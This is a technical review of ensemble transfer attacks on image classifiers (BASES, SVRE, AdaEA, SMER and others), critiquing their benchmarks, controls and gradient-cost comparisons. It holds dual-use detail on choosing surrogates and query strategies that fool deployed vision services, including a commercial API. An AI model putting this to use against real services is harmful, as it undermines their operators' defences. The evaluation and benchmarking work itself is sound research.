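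On ImageNet, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 40 backward passes, BMAT averaged 15.0% success on ten targets, compared with 8.0% for an ordinary iterative attack. BMAT took about 47% longer to run. The 40 passes seem to exclude its implicit-gradient calculation, because three rounds of ten inner updates, plus ten final steps, already add up to 40.

The soft weights had a mixed effect in an ablation on image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. The researchers measured how much the predicted regions still overlapped with the true ones, so lower overlap means a stronger attack. With the convolutional network FCN as the surrogate, adding soft weights to the learned start made the attack slightly weaker on seven other convolutional networks, raising the average overlap from 2.9% to 3.3%, and slightly stronger on two transformers, lowering it from 33.6% to 32.5%.

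The choice of stand-in had a larger effect. On ImageNet, BMAT can use randomly perturbed copies of ResNet-50 as the stand-in, so the attack needs no second architecture. Replacing these copies with Inception v3 raised the success rate from 38.0% to 44.5% on three adversarially trained Inception-type networks and from 28.1% to 32.4% on transformers, but lowered it by a percentage point on ordinary convolutional targets.

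In a segmentation test with a convolutional surrogate, Liu, Guo and Gao replaced a convolutional stand-in with the transformer Segformer. Overlap on Segformer itself fell from 31.0% to 12.3%, but overlap on Setr, an unseen transformer, fell only from 45.4% to 41.9%. Optimising transfer to one transformer helped against another, but the improvement on the unseen model was less than a fifth as large.

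## Setting model weights by querying the target

AdaEA and HEAT weight each surrogate by how well its gradient works on the other surrogates, which doesn't show which surrogate most resembles the target. A few queries to the target might show this. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* introduced BASES in 2022, an attack that raises or lowers one surrogate's weight at a time and keeps whichever change works better on the target. BASES often succeeds within three queries, but there is good reason to doubt that the weights are why.

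### The two-level search

BASES works on two levels. The inner level runs on the attacker's machine and computes an image for a given set of weights. The outer level submits that image to the target and uses the output to change the weights.

For a targeted attack, let $L_k$ be surrogate $k$'s highest score for any other label minus its score for the attacker's chosen label. A negative value means that the attack has succeeded on that surrogate. With $L_{\text{target}}$ defined in the same way for the target model, BASES tries to solve

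$$\min_w\; L_{\text{target}}\big(x^{adv}(w)\big), \qquad x^{adv}(w) = \arg\min_{x'} \sum_k w_k L_k(x'),$$

where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and $x'$ stays within the perturbation cap. The attack proceeds as follows.

1. Give every surrogate weight $1/K$ and take ten sign steps on the weighted sum of the surrogates' losses.
2. Submit the image to the target, and stop if it returns the chosen label.
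3. Pick a surrogate and make two new sets of weights, one with that surrogate's weight raised by $\eta$ and one with it lowered by $\eta$. Rescale both sets to sum to 1.
4. Compute an image with each set and submit both.
5. Keep the weights and the perturbation that gave the lower loss on the target, then return to step 3 with another surrogate. Stop at the first success or when the queries run out.

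With 20 surrogates, every weight starts at 0.05, and $\eta$ is 0.005. Raising one weight and rescaling gives that surrogate 0.0547 and the others 0.0498 each. Lowering it instead gives 0.0452 and 0.0503. BASES then adopts one of these two sets, even if both did worse on the target than the equal weights.

Step 5 requires the target's scores, because a bare label would not show which of two failed images came closer.

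### Why the search is small

An attack that queries the target without surrogates has to work out how each pixel value affects the target's loss. Testing one value takes two queries, one with the value raised and one with it lowered, so a complete gradient estimate for a 224 by 224 colour image would take 301,056 queries. BASES can test the weights of all 20 surrogate models with 40 queries.

Practical query attacks avoid the full calculation by searching a smaller space. Of the attacks that the BASES paper compares against, P-RGF searches 7,500 dimensions, TREMBA 1,568, and ODS and GFCS 1,000 each. TREMBA changes the input of a neural network that generates perturbations, while GFCS follows the gradient of one surrogate at each query.

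Searching over so few numbers can be enough because each set of weights produces a complete perturbation that usually fools the surrogates already. However, the search can reach only the images that some weighting of the pool produces, so if none of those fools the target, further queries won't help.

### Reported success

The main tests used 1,000 images and a perturbation cap of 16/255. The targets were the ImageNet classifiers VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50. The table gives targeted success rates in percent, with the mean number of queries in brackets. BASES could use up to 50 queries per image, and the other attacks could use up to 500.

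| Target | BASES | TREMBA | GFCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 95.9 (3.0) | 89.2 (92) | 89.1 (101) |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.4 (1.8) | 90.5 (70) | 95.2 (76) |
| ResNeXt-50 | 99.7 (1.8) | 85.1 (100) | 92.9 (86) |

These results are the basis for the claim of over 90% targeted success with about three queries. The averages for BASES appear to leave out failed attacks. On VGG-19, the attack failed on 4.1% of images and would have used about 50 queries on each, so including them would raise the mean above 3.0.

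The comparison with TREMBA is uneven, since its generator was trained using four surrogates and BASES had 20. GFCS had the same 20 but used only one per query. BASES also needs far more computation per query. Ten steps on 20 surrogates take 200 gradient evaluations, or about 18 seconds on the researchers' graphics card.

All three targets had close relatives in the pool, which included VGG-13, VGG-16, DenseNet-161, DenseNet-201, ResNeXt-101 and several ResNets, but only one transformer, ViT-B/16. Smaller pools did worse. With ten surrogates, BASES still reached 98% on DenseNet-121, but with four, all three targets were difficult to attack.

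In untargeted attacks, the first query used equal weights and fooled the targets on more than 94% of images. Few images therefore needed a search for better weights.

BASES also did well on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial labelling service whose models and label set the researchers did not know. With perturbations capped at 12/255, it changed the service's top label on 91 of 100 images, using 2.9 queries on average. TREMBA's paper reported eight queries for a similar test. However, any change of top label counted as a success, even one to a near-synonym.

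### How much the weights contribute

On VGG-19, the attack's success rate rose from 54% at the first query to 96% after 50 queries. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* attributes this rise to the search over weights. But BASES also makes a new attempt with each query, and some of those attempts would probably succeed without feedback from the target.

The target's scores cannot influence BASES's choice of weights until the fourth query. The first query uses equal weights, and the next two raise and lower the weight of a surrogate that BASES picks without using the first query's result. On DenseNet-121, the attack succeeded at the first query for 75.5% of images. Given the overall mean of 1.8 queries, the other successful attacks needed about four on average, so many of them must have succeeded before the scores had any effect.

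The weights also stay close to equal. A budget of 50 queries allows 24 updates after the initial query. If BASES goes through the 20 surrogates in order, it adjusts 16 weights once and four twice. Apart from the small effect of rescaling, every weight ends between 0.04 and 0.06, so the surrogate most like the target never comes close to dominating.

Such small changes have little direct effect on the gradient. If the 20 gradients are unrelated and equally long, the first weight update flips about 0.7% of the signs in their weighted sum. AdaEA's much larger adjustments can flip 19% of the signs in a pool of four surrogates. Small early differences could still produce quite different final images, because surrogate gradients change direction sharply from one step to the next, but the weight change would then act much like a little random noise.

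Several of the paper's checks fit this explanation. Changing $\eta$ from 0.001 to 0.02 made little difference, although the larger value moves each weight 20 times as far. Five random orders of the surrogates gave nearly identical results, even though an attack that ends within three queries has adjusted only one weight. Using the exact gradient of the target's loss with respect to the weights, which requires full access to the target, did no better than the ordinary search. The researchers conclude that BASES is robust to its settings and that its simple updates are as good as exact ones, but the same results would appear if the direction of the updates hardly mattered.

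The rise from 54% to 96% may also come partly from extra gradient steps. BASES keeps the better perturbation along with its weights, apparently as the starting point for the next attempt. If so, an image that uses all 50 queries has gone through about 250 sign steps by the last query, compared with ten by the first.

The best evidence that weights matter is a set of plots of the target's loss for every possible weighting of three surrogates. In many cases, some weightings fool the target and others fail, so a good weighting can be worth finding. But the plots cover the whole range of weights, whereas a 50-query search with 20 surrogates tries only weightings that are close to equal. BASES can move the weights further when the pool is small, because with four surrogates the same 24 updates adjust each weight six times.

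### Repeated attempts without weight updates

To measure how much the weight updates help, researchers need a control attack that gets the same number of queries but uses them only to check for success. The control would keep the weights equal, submit a new image with each query and stop when one succeeds. Rerunning the attack from the same starting point would reproduce the same image, so each attempt needs a random start or additional steps.

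The next table uses a simple calculation to show how strong this control could be. In every row, the first attempt succeeds on 54% of images, as on VGG-19, but the rows differ in how evenly that chance is spread across images. In the last two rows, the attack always succeeds on some images and has a small chance on the rest at each attempt, independent of earlier attempts.

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 50 attempts |
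|---|---|---|---|
| 54% on every image | 54% | 98% | 100% |
| Certain on 52% of images, 5% on the rest | 54% | 63% | 96% |
| Certain on 54% of images, 1% on the rest | 54% | 56% | 72% |

A 5% chance of success on the harder images would be enough to match BASES's final success rate without any weight updates, but successful attacks would then average about eight queries instead of three. A mixture of easier and harder images could produce both the success rate and the query count, but so could a search that helps, and only running the control can distinguish these explanations.

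The paper also compares BASES with Square Attack, which tries random square patches of pixels. When the first query to DenseNet-121 failed, continuing with Square Attack succeeded on 34% of the images within 500 queries, whereas BASES succeeded on about 98%. This shows that new perturbations from the surrogates work much better than random changes to the pixels. But BASES computes a new surrogate attack for each query and also changes the weights, so the comparison cannot show which of these helped.

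A test on targets that return only a label comes closer to the control. The researchers ran BASES against VGG-19, stored every perturbation it submitted, and tried them one after another on six other models, using each returned label only to check for success. This worked on almost every image for five of the six models, including ResNet-34 and ConvNeXt-Base. On the transformer ViT-L/16, success rose from 18% to 63%.

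The weights in this test could not have adapted to any of the six targets, and such adaptation seemed hardly necessary. But VGG-19's scores had guided the stored sequence, so this was not an equal-weight attack, and VGG-19 in effect served as an additional surrogate.

### TransferBench

Brau and seven co-authors ran the missing control in TransferBench, a benchmark for attacks that combine several surrogates with queries. It covers 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, grouped into three kinds of scenario. The homogeneous scenario uses surrogates from the target's own architecture family, the heterogeneous scenario uses surrogates from other families, and the robust scenario uses robust models as targets. The benchmark tests the ImageNet attacks against eight target models.

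The benchmark tests eight published attacks: SubSpace, SimBA-ODS, Hybrid, GFCS, BASES, GAA, DSA and DSWEA. DSWEA, from 2025, is a successor to BASES. According to Brau, DSWEA used 10 surrogates in its original paper and BASES used 20, while the other six attacks used three or four. The attacks also use queries differently. Hybrid, for example, starts from a perturbation computed on surrogates and then searches the pixels directly, so it does not depend on surrogate weights.

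Each attack receives the same query budget in every scenario. Brau scores it by its success rate and by the average number of queries per success. The average is meaningful only alongside the success rate because it excludes images on which the attack failed. An attack that quickly fools the easy images and fails on the rest can therefore look very efficient.

The baselines include attacks that make no queries and a "naive average", which weights the surrogates equally and queries the target only to check whether the current image works. According to Brau, using the target's outputs to refine the attack never improved on the naive average, and in fact did worse. The published attacks trailed the baselines in every scenario. The paper's abstract is slightly more cautious, describing the benefit of refinement as little to none.

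Queries are still useful. The naive average also uses them, and an attacker who can check several attempts will succeed more often than one who must rely on a single image. The benchmark casts doubt on using the scores to decide what to try next. This is good news for attackers in one respect, because checking for success requires only the target's label, which many services provide even when they hide the scores.

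Brau attributes most of the differences in success to the choice of surrogates. Attacks transferred well when the pool came from the target's own family and much worse when it came from other families. By this explanation, earlier attacks did well largely because their surrogates resembled their targets. The BASES results fit this pattern. Success was near-perfect on VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50, which all had relatives in the pool, but 63% on ViT-L/16, which had only one relative there.

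### More queries or better surrogates

In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) independently tested BASES against standard and robust ImageNet models, using ten standard surrogates and untargeted attacks with a tight cap of 4/255. BASES fooled a standard ResNet-50 on 81.1% of images, but an adversarially trained one on only 2.8%.

Additional queries did not close this gap. In one test, doubling the query budget raised BASES's success rate on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 13.8% to 14.1%, and even at four times the original budget the rate remained far below that on the ordinary model. This test probably used a larger cap, since its success rates are higher throughout.

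Changing the surrogates had a much larger effect. Djilani and colleagues attacked a robust transformer, Swin-L, first with ordinary surrogates and then with robust ones, including Swin-B, a smaller model from the same family with the same kind of training. Success rose from 1.3% to 12.6%. Against the ordinary ResNet-50, the same change reduced success from 81.1% to 17.9%. An attacker therefore benefits from surrogates that resemble the target in both training and architecture, but needs some knowledge of the target to choose them.

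Gradient similarity follows the same pattern. Across 1,000 images, the gradients of robust targets had higher cosine similarity to the gradients of robust surrogates than to those of ordinary surrogates, even when the architectures were very different.

The robust targets also show a limitation of searching over only a few model weights. When the surrogates are unsuitable, a search over pixels can find perturbations that no weighting of them would produce. Square Attack, which uses no surrogates, fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 16.1% of images and Swin-L on 8.7%, compared with 2.8% and 1.3% for BASES with ordinary surrogates. The two attacks had separate query budgets, so these results don't compare their efficiency.

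### Limits of the TransferBench result

The main objection to TransferBench concerns pool size. Brau treats the large pools in some earlier work as a flaw, since an attacker with 20 surrogates is more likely to have one that resembles the target. This concern about realism is reasonable, but it also means that a poor result for BASES with a smaller pool would not refute the original result with 20 surrogates.

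A smaller pool could hurt BASES because it offers fewer distinct perturbations to search and is less likely to contain a suitable surrogate. But each surrogate in a small pool gets more updates, so the weights can move further from equality, and any benefit from the search's feedback is most likely to be visible. With 20 surrogates and the published step size, the weights hardly move, so updating them is unlikely to be much more valuable than in a small pool.

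The eight attacks are specific methods with specific settings, so their failure to beat the naive average also does not rule out a better way to use the same answers from the target. BASES changes one weight slightly and compares two images, which is a slow way to learn which surrogates resemble the target. An attack could instead start with a few very different weightings, such as mostly transformers or mostly convolutional networks, then concentrate on the kind that came closest. This would help most with a mixed pool and a target that resembles only a small part of it.

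The finding about similarity does not separate the effect of similar gradients from that of shared architecture, and neither does the comparison of detector pools by Liu, Wang and colleagues. The finding still supports the practical conclusion that the choice of surrogates matters more than the rule for updating their weights.

As of December 2026, neither the BASES team nor the DSWEA team appears to have published a reply. A direct test of their claims would compare BASES, using its original 20 surrogates and targeted labels, with an equal-weight attack that makes the same number of queries and takes the same number of gradient steps between queries. The test should include targets such as ViT-L/16, where the first attempt usually fails and better weighting could help most.

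## Comparisons at equal gradient cost and in common tests

TransferBench gave its equal-weight baseline the same query budget as the attacks it was compared with. The equivalent control for offline attacks would be to give the baseline the same number of gradient evaluations. Most papers instead give every method ten iterations, although a single iteration can take four gradient evaluations or several dozen. Two research groups did test their methods with equal numbers of gradient evaluations. A 2026 benchmark later ran the main methods under common conditions but did not equalise the number of gradient evaluations.

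### The cost of one iteration

The table shows the work each published algorithm does in one outer iteration with four surrogates. Some attacks also run images forward through a surrogate without computing a gradient. A forward pass takes about half the work of a gradient evaluation, because backpropagating to the pixels takes roughly as much arithmetic as computing the output. The last column gives the work for ten iterations in gradient evaluations, counting each forward pass as half.

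| Attack | Gradient evaluations | Extra forward passes | Approximate total, ten iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 4 | 0 | 40 |
| Common Weakness Attack, serial step only | 4 | 0 | 40 |
| Common Weakness Attack | 8 | 0 | 80 |
| AdaEA | 8 | 16 | 160 |
| SVRE | 36 | 0 | 360 |
| SMER | 16 | 64 | 480 |

SVRE needs four evaluations for the ensemble gradient and two for each of its 16 trial steps. AdaEA computes four separate gradients, tests four trial images on all four surrogates, and then computes the weighted gradient. SMER needs only one gradient per trial step, but it also runs every trial image through all the surrogates to update its weights.

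Yang and colleagues' timings roughly fit these counts. SVRE took about nine times as long as equal weights, as the table predicts. SMER took about 20 times as long, rather than the predicted 12. One would expect a ratio of 20 if each of the 64 extra passes took as long as a full gradient evaluation. That would happen if the code backpropagated through the networks when updating the ensemble weights, although the update needs only the networks' logits.

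SVRE could use fewer gradient evaluations than its published algorithm does. At every trial step, the algorithm recomputes the drawn surrogate's gradient at the outer image, even though that image does not change during the loop. Storing this gradient for each of the four surrogates would reduce the number of evaluations from 36 to 24 with fused logits, or to 20 with fused losses. This would not work unchanged for base attacks that transform the image at random, because they produce a different gradient each time.

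The counts also don't measure running time. An attacker with four graphics cards can run the equal-weight ensemble's four evaluations at once, but SVRE and SMER must take their 16 trial steps one after another.

Xiong and colleagues consider SVRE's extra time acceptable given its results, and point out that other transfer attacks also take a lot of computation. Variance tuning, for example, samples 20 neighbouring images at each iteration. With four surrogates, it needs 84 gradient evaluations per iteration, more than twice as many as SVRE.

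### SVRE against a longer equal-weight attack

Xiong and colleagues tested whether SVRE's gain came simply from more computation by running the equal-weight ensemble for longer. With MI-FGSM as the base attack, they allowed it up to 360 gradient evaluations, which is equivalent to 90 iterations of the equal-weight ensemble or ten of SVRE. The equal-weight ensemble's success on three adversarially trained targets gradually fell as the number of evaluations rose, and SVRE was still far ahead at 360.

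This rules out the simplest explanation, that any attack would improve if it ran for longer. But it doesn't show that SVRE uses the extra computation well, because running the same attack for longer is a weak baseline. Dong and colleagues had already found that more iterations of I-FGSM reduce transfer.

The step size also matters, and the paper does not specify it for the longer runs. The published algorithm divides the perturbation cap by the number of iterations, which would reduce the step from 1.6 to about 0.18 for a 90-iteration run. If the step stayed at 1.6, the attack could cross the whole permitted range of a pixel value several times.

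A more demanding control would use the extra evaluations on nearby images. With eight neighbours instead of 20, variance tuning computes nine gradients per surrogate, or exactly 36 evaluations for a pool of four. If SVRE's benefit comes mainly from measuring gradients away from the current image, this attack should recover much of it. Xiong and colleagues did not run this test.

Another option is to use the gradient evaluations on more surrogates. In Yang and colleagues' tests, weighting all 20 models equally beat SVRE on four of them by about 13 points, with little more than half as many gradient evaluations. An attacker with no more than four models can't do this, but for anyone else it looks much better than an inner loop.

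### The Common Weakness Attack at different iteration counts

Chen, Zhang and colleagues' attack uses twice as many gradient evaluations per iteration as MI-FGSM, so they called a comparison at equal iterations unfair. They plotted average success over their 31 targets against the number of iterations, and their attack led at every count. They report that it led even when limited to five iterations, which use as many gradient evaluations as ten iterations of MI-FGSM.

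The test equalises gradient evaluations but leaves other settings different. With a perturbation cap of 16, the Common Weakness Attack changes each pixel value by 3.2 per iteration, a fifth of the cap, whereas MI-FGSM normally changes it by 1.6, a tenth. The Common Weakness Attack can therefore reach the cap in five iterations. If MI-FGSM kept its usual step in the shorter runs, it could change a pixel value by only 8 in five iterations and would need ten to reach the cap. In ten iterations, the Common Weakness Attack could move twice that distance in total, which leaves room to reverse earlier steps.

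The attacks also differ in how they use momentum. The Common Weakness Attack keeps one running sum inside the loop over surrogates and another outside it. Its published algorithm sets the inner sum to zero only at the start of the attack, so gradients from the first iteration still influence the trial steps of the last. SVRE resets its inner sum at every iteration, and MI-FGSM has only the outer sum. Testing an equal-weight attack with a larger step and a second momentum term would show how much these choices contribute.

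Chen, Zhang and colleagues also tried different values of their own inner step size, but took each competitor's settings from its original paper. Those settings had mostly been tuned on other surrogates, and none had been tuned for this pool of four ordinary ResNets and two adversarially trained models.

The attack's serial step is a cleaner comparison because, on its own, it needs exactly as many gradient computations as equal weights. In the main test, the version with outer momentum averaged roughly 90% over the 31 targets, while MI-FGSM averaged 71.6%. This is probably the best evidence that a different way of combining surrogates can improve transfer without extra computation. However, it comes from the unusual pool with adversarially trained surrogates, and the largest gains were on adversarially trained targets. The gain could also come from giving every surrogate's gradient the same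 length, which an equal-weight attack could do without computing more gradients.

### Four attacks on the standard pool

Chen, Zhang and colleagues report in an appendix the results of rerunning several attacks on the pool that most older papers use: Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and a 152-layer ResNet. Every attack ran for ten iterations with a perturbation cap of 16/255. The next table averages their published success rates (%) over 12 ordinary convolutional networks, three transformers and eight adversarially trained models. The gradient costs are based on each method's published settings.

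| Attack | Gradient evaluations per image | Convolutional | Transformers | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, equal weights | 40 | 77.9 | 56.6 | 34.9 |
| Common Weakness Attack | 80 | 89.9 | 57.9 | 37.3 |
| SVRE | 360 | 84.3 | 61.8 | 37.3 |
| VMI-FGSM, equal weights | 840 | 90.2 | 81.7 | 43.7 |

Every alternative beats plain MI-FGSM on all three groups, so the extra computation does help. The Common Weakness Attack does better than SVRE on convolutional networks with less than a quarter of the gradient evaluations, but SVRE leads by about four points on transformers. SVRE gains on transformers here, whereas Yao and colleagues and Tang and colleagues measured losses with other pools.

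VMI-FGSM, which applies variance tuning to the equal-weight ensemble, performs best on every group. It beats SVRE by almost 20 points on transformers, but it uses more than twice as many gradient evaluations, so these results can't show which method is better with the same number of evaluations. They do show that changing the base attack can help far more than changing how the attack combines its surrogates.

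SVRE's gain on adversarially trained models was 2.4 points in this rerun, compared with 10.2 in Xiong and colleagues' test. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of targets, because six of the eight in the rerun are ResNets or XCiT transformers that resist every attack fairly well. The gains were closer on an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 that both tests included, at 4.7 and 6.8 points.

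### AdaEA's rerun of SVRE

The AdaEA paper reports much less favourable results for SVRE. Chen and colleagues ran SVRE with the same mixed pool and attack settings as AdaEA. The table gives mean success rates in percent over eight targets. The two rows for I-FGSM on CIFAR-10 differ because the tests used slightly different targets.

| Data set and base attack | Equal weights | SVRE | Difference |
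|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, I-FGSM | 46.38 | 46.39 | +0.01 |
| CIFAR-100, I-FGSM | 63.8 | 66.2 | +2.5 |
| CIFAR-10, I-FGSM | 26.6 | 29.4 | +2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, I-FGSM (second test) | 28.0 | 30.1 | +2.1 |
| CIFAR-10, single-step attack | 12.8 | 21.3 | +8.5 |
| CIFAR-10, MI-FGSM | 37.1 | 23.0 | −14.0 |
| CIFAR-10, DI-FGSM | 72.4 | 33.5 | −39.0 |

Chen and colleagues described SVRE's four inner steps in this test as its default, but the rule in Xiong and colleagues' paper gives 16 inner steps for a pool of four surrogates. Each step draws one surrogate at random, so four steps include all four surrogates 9% of the time, compared with 96% for 16 steps.

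The shorter loop may explain the tiny gain on ImageNet, but it does not easily explain losses of 14 and 39 points. Judging by Xiong and colleagues' own test of loop length, four steps should have reduced the gain, not caused a loss.

The effect of momentum is also suspicious. In the second CIFAR-10 test, adding momentum raised the equal-weight ensemble's success rate by nine points but lowered SVRE's by seven. Momentum helped SVRE in its original tests and helps almost every other transfer attack, so a coding error or a bad combination of settings seems more likely than a real weakness of this size. One possible cause is the inner step of 2 under a cap of 8, which lets the trial image cross the whole permitted distance in a single loop.

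These results have had a longer life than they deserve, because the HEAT paper apparently reuses some of them as its SVRE baseline.

### SMER's copied baselines

Tang and colleagues compared SMER with two baselines, equal weights and SVRE, on three adversarially trained models and six input defences, using four base attacks. All 72 success rates for the baselines match the figures in Xiong and colleagues' paper after rounding to one decimal place.

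The SVRE figures are averages over five runs with different random seeds. A new experiment would be very unlikely to match all 36 to within rounding, so Tang and colleagues almost certainly copied them. Copying a published baseline is common and saves computation, but the comparison is fair only if the new method ran under the same conditions.

There are signs that it did not. Xiong and colleagues used a 7 by 7 pixel kernel for the two base attacks that smooth the gradient with a Gaussian kernel, while Tang and colleagues state 5 by 5. The defences may also have differed. One defence, bit-depth reduction, removes fine differences in pixel values before classification. The table shows success rates (%) against this defence and the adversarially trained models.

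| Base attack | SVRE, bit-depth reduction | AdaEA, bit-depth reduction | SVRE, adversarially trained | AdaEA, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 31.0 | 46.5 | 34.0 | 28.6 |
| MI-FGSM | 43.4 | 69.8 | 54.2 | 37.0 |
| TIM | 62.3 | 87.1 | 84.4 | 78.6 |
| TI-DIM | 72.9 | 89.8 | 93.0 | 82.2 |

Tang and colleagues appear to have run AdaEA themselves. AdaEA trails the copied SVRE results on adversarially trained models with every base attack, but beats them by 15 to 26 points against bit-depth reduction. AdaEA might be especially effective against this defence, but the same pattern would appear if the newer test used a weaker version of it. A weaker version would also inflate SMER's lead over SVRE on the input defences.

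SMER's lead over AdaEA does not have this problem, since both are new runs. The test with two convolutional and two transformer surrogates also avoids it, because Xiong and colleagues had published no results for that test to copy. In that test, SMER's advantage depends heavily on the base attack. With I-FGSM, SMER beat AdaEA by 3.7 points on convolutional targets and only 0.2 on transformers, while using about three times as much computation. With TI-DIM, it led by about 20 points on convolutional networks and 29 on transformers.

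### Main results of the 2026 benchmark

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues avoids some of these problems by running the methods in one framework with the same images, cap and number of iterations. Its surrogates were ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet v2 and Inception v3, all convolutional. The next table lists the published success rates (%) alongside the approximate number of gradient computations from the earlier count.

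| Attack | Gradient evaluations per image | All 13 models | 4 transformers | 5 defended models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 40 | 66.8 | 54.4 | 50.4 |
| AdaEA | 160 | 67.1 | 54.1 | 51.5 |
| SVRE | 360 | 66.2 | 54.2 | 49.2 |
| SMER | 480 | 65.3 | 55.3 | 48.7 |
| Common Weakness Attack | 80 | 59.7 | 39.7 | 46.0 |
| MBA | not given | 74.1 | 71.0 | 56.6 |

AdaEA, SVRE and SMER perform almost the same as equal weights, despite requiring four to 12 times as much computation. On transformers, the success rates of the four methods differ by at most 1.2 points. With 1,000 images, a success rate near 50% on a single target has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Comparing methods on the same images reduces that uncertainty somewhat, but the benchmark includes no error bars or repeated runs, and differences this small could easily be due to chance.

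Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that "simple equal-weight averaging is suboptimal" and that methods which adapt weights or regularise gradients do better. They cite SVRE, AdaEA, the Common Weakness Attack and SMER as support. In their own table, AdaEA's overall average is 0.3 points higher than that of equal weights, and the other three methods have lower averages than equal weights.

The defended models don't change this picture much. AdaEA's small lead there comes mostly from HGD, a defence that removes noise from the image before classification, where it succeeded on 66.3% of images and equal weights on 63.0%. Another defence, NRP, offers almost no protection in this test: all the methods in the table except MBA succeeded against it on more than 90% of images. With ResNet-50 as the only surrogate, MI-FGSM succeeded against NRP on 58.5% of images, so the classifier behind NRP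 may closely resemble one of the other three surrogates.

### The Common Weakness Attack's poor result

The Common Weakness Attack did clearly worse than equal weights, trailing by nearly 15 points on transformers. In Chen, Zhang and colleagues' own test with four ordinary ResNets, it also trailed MI-FGSM on transformers, but only by about five points. The attack works best when the pool includes adversarially trained models with small gradients, and the benchmark includes no such models.

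The order in which the attack visits the surrogates may be a further cause. The attack fooled VGG-16, MobileNet v2 and Inception v3 on practically every image, but ResNet-50 on only 87.1%. The published algorithm uses a fixed order, and the benchmark lists ResNet-50 first. If the benchmark kept that order, the large trial steps on the later surrogates may have partly undone the progress on ResNet-50. Running the attack with a random order would test this without extra computation.

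### Why MBA leads

MBA is the only ensemble method in the benchmark that clearly beats equal weights. It leads by 7.3 points overall and by almost 17 on transformers. It succeeded on 90.8% of images against HGD, compared with 63.0% for equal weights.

Wang and colleagues describe MBA as maximising the average loss over several models, which it samples after training a surrogate further. It does not adapt model weights or remove gradient conflict, so the best ensemble attack in the benchmark is in effect still a plain average, but over more models. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' results, where adding surrogates helped far more than changing how four of them were combined.

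The comparison doesn't control for computation, because the benchmark reports neither how many gradient evaluations MBA used nor how long its extra training took. It's also unclear which surrogates MBA used. According to the benchmark, every attack in this test used all four, but Ghost Networks, which attacks perturbed copies of a network, fooled ResNet-50 on 99.3% of images and Inception v3 on only 51.6%. That second rate would be surprisingly low if Inception v3 were a surrogate, so the benchmark may have used only ResNet-50 as the surrogate for Ghost Networks. MBA's results don't show whether it also used only ResNet-50. If it did, its lead over the four-model attacks is even more impressive.

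More training does not guarantee success, as LGV, which attacks its further-trained models one after another, averaged only 58.8% overall. The two methods produce and combine their models differently, so their results do not show how much averaging alone helps.

### Gains from changing the image

In the benchmark's single-surrogate tests with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, MI-FGSM fooled the four transformers on 22.8% of images on average. Resizing and padding the image at random before each gradient evaluation raised this to 40.5% without any additional gradient evaluations. This gain of almost 18 percentage points is far larger than any that SVRE, AdaEA or SMER achieved over equal weights.

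OPS, a newer attack that combines image transformations with random perturbations, reached 94.8% on the same transformers with ResNet-50 as its only surrogate. That is much higher than any result with four surrogates, although the benchmark does not equalize the number of gradient computations for OPS either.

Wang and colleagues advise against comparing attacks across categories in this way, because an attacker can use a transformation and an ensemble together. This is a fair point, and it also means that a useful test of an ensemble method should show what the method adds to a strong transformation. The benchmark builds its ensemble attacks on plain MI-FGSM by default, so it does not measure this.

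### Targeted attacks

Wang and colleagues also tested some ensemble methods on targeted attacks, with 300 iterations instead of ten, but did not include SMER or the Common Weakness Attack. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which each attack produced the chosen label. SASD-WS is a targeted method that retrains its surrogate and uses a rescaled copy of it to imitate an ensemble of pruned networks.

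| Attack | 4 convolutional networks | 4 transformers | All 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 84.7 | 0.6 | 26.2 |
| SVRE | 22.3 | 3.9 | 9.6 |
| AdaEA | 25.9 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| MBA | 76.6 | 40.7 | 40.5 |
| SASD-WS | 79.6 | 38.0 | 42.2 |

The overall average is especially misleading here. Equal weights average almost 17 points higher than SVRE, but nearly all of their success is on the surrogates. SVRE does slightly better on transformers, though both rates are too low to be of much practical use. MBA and SASD-WS transfer far better, and both depend on training the surrogates further.

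SVRE and AdaEA mostly failed even on their own surrogates, despite having full access to them. Over 300 iterations, SVRE uses 10,800 gradient evaluations per image, compared with 1,200 for equal weighting. An attack with that much computation should be able to fool its surrogates, so SVRE's settings or code may not suit targeted attacks.

AdaEA produced the chosen label for 78.2% of images on Inception v3 but only 0.5% on VGG-16. This could be an extreme case of its tendency to concentrate on one surrogate. The weighting formula also needs to change for targeted attacks, because it gives more weight to a gradient that produces a higher loss on the other surrogates, while a targeted attack succeeds by lowering the loss for the chosen label. Unchanged, the formula would give the most weight to the gradient that transfers worst.

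The benchmark does not include SMER, so it also provides no test of Tang and colleagues' report that SMER beat SVRE by more than 20 points in targeted attacks with TI-DIM.

### No mixed pool

The benchmark's other major gap is the lack of a pool with both convolutional networks and transformers. Chen and colleagues designed AdaEA for such pools and found its largest gains there. Tang and colleagues also emphasise mixed pools in arguing for SMER. When all the surrogates are convolutional, an adaptive method can only choose among fairly similar models, none of which represents the transformers it will attack.

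A result close to that of equal weights in this benchmark is therefore weak evidence about mixed pools. But the published gains with mixed pools come mainly from researchers testing their own methods. Yao and colleagues' more independent test of SVRE used a different pool and did not include AdaEA or SMER. Rerunning the benchmark with two of its transformers in the pool and the other two as targets would provide much of the missing evidence.

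### Unfair comparisons in the wider literature

In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023), Li, Guo and colleagues found that some earlier papers on transfer attacks had made unfair comparisons and considered too few surrogate and target models. They therefore built TA-Bench, a benchmark that implements more than 30 methods and compares them on ten ImageNet models.

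Wang and colleagues identify two further differences that can go unnoticed, the first of which is the model version. Newer ResNet weights in the software library torchvision were trained with stronger image augmentation and are more robust. Two papers can therefore both report results for "ResNet-50" but use networks that differ considerably in how hard they are to attack. Baseline results copied from earlier papers thus become riskier to rely on as they age.

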